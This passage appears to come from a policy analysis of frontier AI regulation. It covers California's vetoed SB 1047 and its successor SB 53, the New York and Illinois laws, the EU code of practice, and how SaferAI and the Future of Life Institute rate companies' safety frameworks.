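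The fines were modest, at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, while the bill's definition of critical harm started at $500 million of damage. Damages, including punitive damages, would probably have been a stronger deterrent than the fines.

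### Supporters and opponents

Wiener mainly argued that the public should not have to depend on unenforceable promises. He told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Anthropic's 2026 rewrite gives that argument some support. SB 1047 would have let a company change its plan if it published the new version within 30 days, but it would still have banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

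Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, backed the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also backed it. He told The Markup that he had seen a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed the bill would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it. That model would have been too small for the bill's main duties to apply, by the committee's estimate of model sizes, but the whistleblower protections also covered smaller models that could cause critical harm.

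The Seoul signatories were divided over the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected in its letter to enforcement by state agencies and hardly discussed what developers would have to do. Wiener also pointed out that Congress had passed almost no major technology law for decades, and that leaving California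 would not help a company because the duties applied to anyone doing business there.

Google warned in its letter that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Meta was more specific. In June, a few weeks after promising at Seoul to test its models against thresholds, it wrote that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety tests the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A company can reasonably promise to try immature methods without wanting a court to judge the results. But the bill let developers choose the tests, and Wiener argued that lawmakers would never act if they waited for completely clear standards.

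Meta's stronger objection concerned open-weight models, which other people can modify. The shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, but the duty of reasonable care covered many modified copies. The Assembly committee, which supported the bill, doubted in June that developers could guarantee the safety of such copies. It noted that a model's behaviour can start to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. The later change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" eased this problem, but a developer of open-weight models would still have faced more legal risk than one that kept its weights private.

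The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto, arguing that the bill required "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". Neither charge fits the final text well, because its standard was reasonable care, which is not a guarantee and depends on how the developer behaved. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress also urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

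### The veto

Newsom (2024) rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

He objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, and the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

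Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and regretted that the governor's office had not raised these points while the legislature could still amend the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered the veto message line by line. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* he summarised most of the bill's requirements as having a policy, telling the state what it is and following it.

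Newsom's point about size was good. If training becomes 2.8 times more efficient every year, as Anthropic estimated in its 2024 policy, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need a tenth as many just over two years later. A state agency could have lowered the computation limit starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million limit. His point about use is weaker, because a general-purpose model that can help design a pathogen has that ability even if most customers use it to write emails.

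### What became law later

Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. An earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. It also does not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

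Anthropic endorsed SB 53 because it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The law is close to what the company proposed in July 2024, but it doesn't tie liability for a catastrophe to the quality of a developer's safety plan. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further than transparency because the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but a weak framework contains few commitments that a company could be fined for breaking.

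New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, builds on SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but does not require an outside audit. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and imposes similar framework duties. Senator Scott Wiener's office describes it as the country's first law to require third-party safety auditors. The yearly audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), two years later than SB 1047 would have required them.

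The European Union instead used a voluntary code, the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which gives companies a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must write a framework, implement it and give it to the EU's AI Office. They must usually also let independent evaluators test these models, though the code does not require an outside audit of whether they follow the framework. Generally, the most they have to publish is a summary. Mistral signed the code, so it may have a framework that regulators can read but the public cannot.

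## Rating the frameworks from outside

SB 1047 would have let courts compare a developer's safety plan with those of its rivals, but it was vetoed, and nonprofits have done most of the comparing. SaferAI, based in France, published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, three days after the veto. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index that December. Both have ranked Anthropic first in every round so far and found every company well short of what they consider adequate. They agree less about the other companies, largely because they grade different things.

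### SaferAI's first ratings

SaferAI rated six companies on a scale from 0 to 5, where anything above 4 counted as strong. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.2, which was rated "moderate". Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", while xAI scored 0.

SaferAI's researchers read what each company had published, including research papers and reports on particular models, but did not test any models. They judged how the company searched for risks, how it decided which risks were acceptable, and how it planned to reduce them. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said xAI scored zero because it had published almost nothing on the subject, and that he hoped it would publish more within six months. xAI published a draft framework less than five months later.

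The companies did worst on risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. None of them had stated one. SaferAI argued that a company implicitly chooses a tolerance when it pairs a capability threshold with a set of safeguards, and that leaving it unstated hides the real disagreement. Suppose two people agree that some misuse of a model could kill a million people, and that the planned safeguards leave a 5% chance of it, for an expected toll of 50,000 deaths. They may still disagree about whether to accept that risk, since stopping work also has downsides, and no test of the model can settle that disagreement.

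Any such figure would be a rough guess today. SaferAI argues that early estimates of nuclear accident risk were also poor, but that making them pushed experts to publish and improve their methods. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that anyone could give quantitative guarantees of safety for "giant black boxes" trained on vast amounts of data. Estimating risk is less demanding than guaranteeing safety, but the opacity of these systems makes both difficult.

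### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covers safety frameworks as one of six domains, alongside risk assessment, current harms, existential safety strategy, governance, and transparency. Staff collected evidence on 42 indicators across these domains from public documents and an 85-question survey of the six companies. xAI and Zhipu answered the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta only pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part.

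Seven experts then graded the evidence: Russell, Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Jessica Newman and Sneha Revanur. Most are academics who work on AI or its governance, and Revanur leads a youth campaign group. They gave US school grades from A to F, using a written description of each grade, and could choose how to weigh the indicators within a domain. At least four experts graded each domain. The Institute averaged their grades, so the framework grade makes up only a sixth of a company's overall result.

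The table shows these grades beside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the latest edition the institute listed as of early December 2026.

| Company | Overall, 2024 | Framework, 2024 | Overall, 2026 | Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | D+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | D- | C (2.01) | C |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | D- | C (2.28) | C+ |
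| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D (1.11) | F | D- (0.88) | D- |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | F | F (0.65) | D |
| Meta | F (0.65) | F | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.87) | D- |
| DeepSeek | – | – | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | F |

The three companies that got an F for frameworks in 2024 had not published a framework. The experts found Anthropic's framework the most comprehensive because it gave more guidance on implementation. They thought OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks had too little detail for an outsider to judge whether they would work. They also thought none of these three frameworks was specific enough about when the company would pause.

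The overall grade is a poor guide to a company's safety framework. Zhipu came fourth in 2024 without one. It and xAI each got a C for transparency, well above Anthropic's D+, partly because the Institute lowered grades by one step for companies that did not engage with the survey. The experts also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against safety rules, including SB 1047, and praised xAI for supporting the bill. A company could fairly object that its view of a bill is not a safety practice, though lobbying against binding rules may be some evidence of how it regards voluntary ones.

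Five of the six companies did not respond when TIME asked for comment on their 2024 grades, and the magazine could not reach Zhipu. Google DeepMind did tell IEEE Spectrum that its approach to AI safety "extends beyond what's captured" by the index. Most of the companies have since become more willing to answer the Institute. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai all returned the 2026 survey, but xAI, for the first time, did not.

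Anthropic's framework grade rose from D+ to B- between the two editions, even though the company had meanwhile given up its unconditional promise to stop. One expert on the 2026 panel wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. But the panel also credited the framework's detailed definitions, thresholds and threat modelling, and its provisions for outside review. The panel had no fixed weights, so those strengths could outweigh the lost promise. Three of the seven experts were also new since 2024, and the Institute had changed the indicators, so the higher grade does not show that the policy had become safer.

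Comparing letter grades between years can also mislead in other ways. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework in 2026, but they received a D- in that domain for signing relevant commitments and having safety teams. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grade in 2024 for frameworks they had published. Zhipu's overall score fell from 1.11 to 0.62 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and rose to 0.88 a year later, though it had no framework at any point.

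Letter grades can also make small differences look large. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but its July score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+.

### Sixty-five criteria

SaferAI's later ratings are narrower but much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in the March 2026 version of their study. One criterion is whether the company has at least described in words the most risk it will accept in each field. This might be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons.

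Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the point, and 50% means it covers the point reasonably well but with important gaps. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it. The study gives the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or a sceptical reader can dispute any of them. The criteria have different weights, but the four groups of criteria count equally.

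| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
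| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| *Median* | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| *Best of all twelve* | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the last row from the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 50% and 10% while another scored 10% and 50%. Each would average 30%, but a company that copied the better provision both times would score 50%. On the real criteria, a company that did this would score 51%, almost three times the median.

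The gap between the best provisions combined and the median framework is widest in governance, where the scores are 75% and 20%. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined reach only 28%. Immature methods are therefore a fairly good defence for low scores in risk analysis but a poor one in governance. A company can make one executive responsible for risk without any new science, yet only Anthropic's framework describes such a position. Seven of the twelve frameworks score 0% for internal audit.

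None of the twelve frameworks scores above 10% for having a way to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. All of them score below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the weakness SaferAI had identified in 2024.

Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They chose it because regulators, investors and the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. They also point out that those industries learned much from accidents, while some AI accidents might be irreversible. That is a good reason to set a high standard, but a high standard makes the percentages easy to misread. Anthropic's score of 34% rates its framework against that standard and does not mean that the company has done a third of what would make its models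 safe.

The score also applies to an older version of Anthropic's RSP, version 2.2 from May 2025, because the study's assessment closed before version 3.0 came out.

### How the method moves the score

Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, in 2024. In July 2025 SaferAI gave the company 35%, according to a news report copied on Longterm Wiki. The lower score doesn't show that Anthropic's safety work had got worse, because SaferAI had switched to scoring frameworks alone, on 65 criteria, as described in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

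To explain the switch, Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic, which described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. If its current framework does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether it continued or was a single experiment. Counting every publication would also favour large companies that publish a lot. The new method is fairer in those respects, but a company with a thin framework now gets no credit for good research.

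Outside raters clearly disagree about how Meta and Google DeepMind compare. SaferAI's study scored Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Stein-Perlman (2025), gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The matching scores for Google DeepMind are a coincidence, since the scales measure different things. Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Google DeepMind's first framework, collected information on what companies were doing for safety in general and weighted each item by its importance. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the scorecard in September 2025.

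Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's score to its more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". But Meta leads in SaferAI's ratings only because it scores 15% for governance and Google DeepMind 11%. Without governance, which SaferAI did not score separately in 2024, the two companies would tie at about 23%, going by the rounded scores.

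A few close judgements could also reverse the order. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one of them from 25% to 50% would raise the overall score by about 0.4 points, so three such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between those two levels is not always sharp. A reader of Stein-Perlman's *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* raised a broader problem by asking what ratings of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI can explain what a score means for a single criterion, but not really for a weighted average of 65.

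The 2026 AI Safety Index rated Google DeepMind's framework (C) above Meta's (C-), although the Future of Life Institute took the index's four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Some of the difference from SaferAI's ratings may come from newer versions of the frameworks. Where the two ratings agree, as in placing Anthropic first and OpenAI second, they support each other less than they seem to because they share evidence.

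Raters can describe the same framework differently. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* credited xAI with quantitative thresholds, while Stelling and colleagues wrote that xAI had removed the specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Both may be right, because a company can drop its thresholds for what a model can do and still set numerical limits on how the model behaves.

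SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third in its study. G42 scored only 24%, and readers can check the reasons for that score. But a company that takes advice from its evaluator is likely to cover what the evaluator looks for, so G42's place above Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft may partly reflect SaferAI's help.

### Words and conduct

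Stelling and colleagues scored "we may consider" lower than "we will", because a framework is supposed to tell outsiders in advance what a company will do. A company with good internal practices but cautious wording can therefore score lower than a careless company that promises a lot. The researchers also recorded whether a framework describes a process, without judging whether the process is any good, so a company could score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold was far too high.

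xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how far a company's text and its conduct can diverge. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests were also above the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. In August xAI published the final version, which no longer contained those thresholds.

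xAI might have said that a draft did not bind it, and there is no evidence that it removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had passed them. Still, someone who read only the August document would not have learned that a model already on the market exceeded the company's earlier limits. SaferAI's 16% for xAI would have been the same whether or not the company had published a model card, because the researchers took each framework at face value.

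The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring conduct because its risk assessment domain covers the tests that companies have carried out. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run a trial with human participants on the flagship model the institute assessed. Such trials are probably the most direct way to learn whether a model helps novices do something dangerous. xAI got a D- for risk assessment, and one expert saw "gaping holes" in its testing, including a lack of data on AI research abilities.

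The Institute still depends on what companies choose to disclose and cannot verify it. For example, it does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish that information. Its panel wanted independent experts to check the companies' own evaluations, but found that almost no company arranges this. Outside testers examine some models before release, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay theirs, which the panel thought limited the testers' independence.
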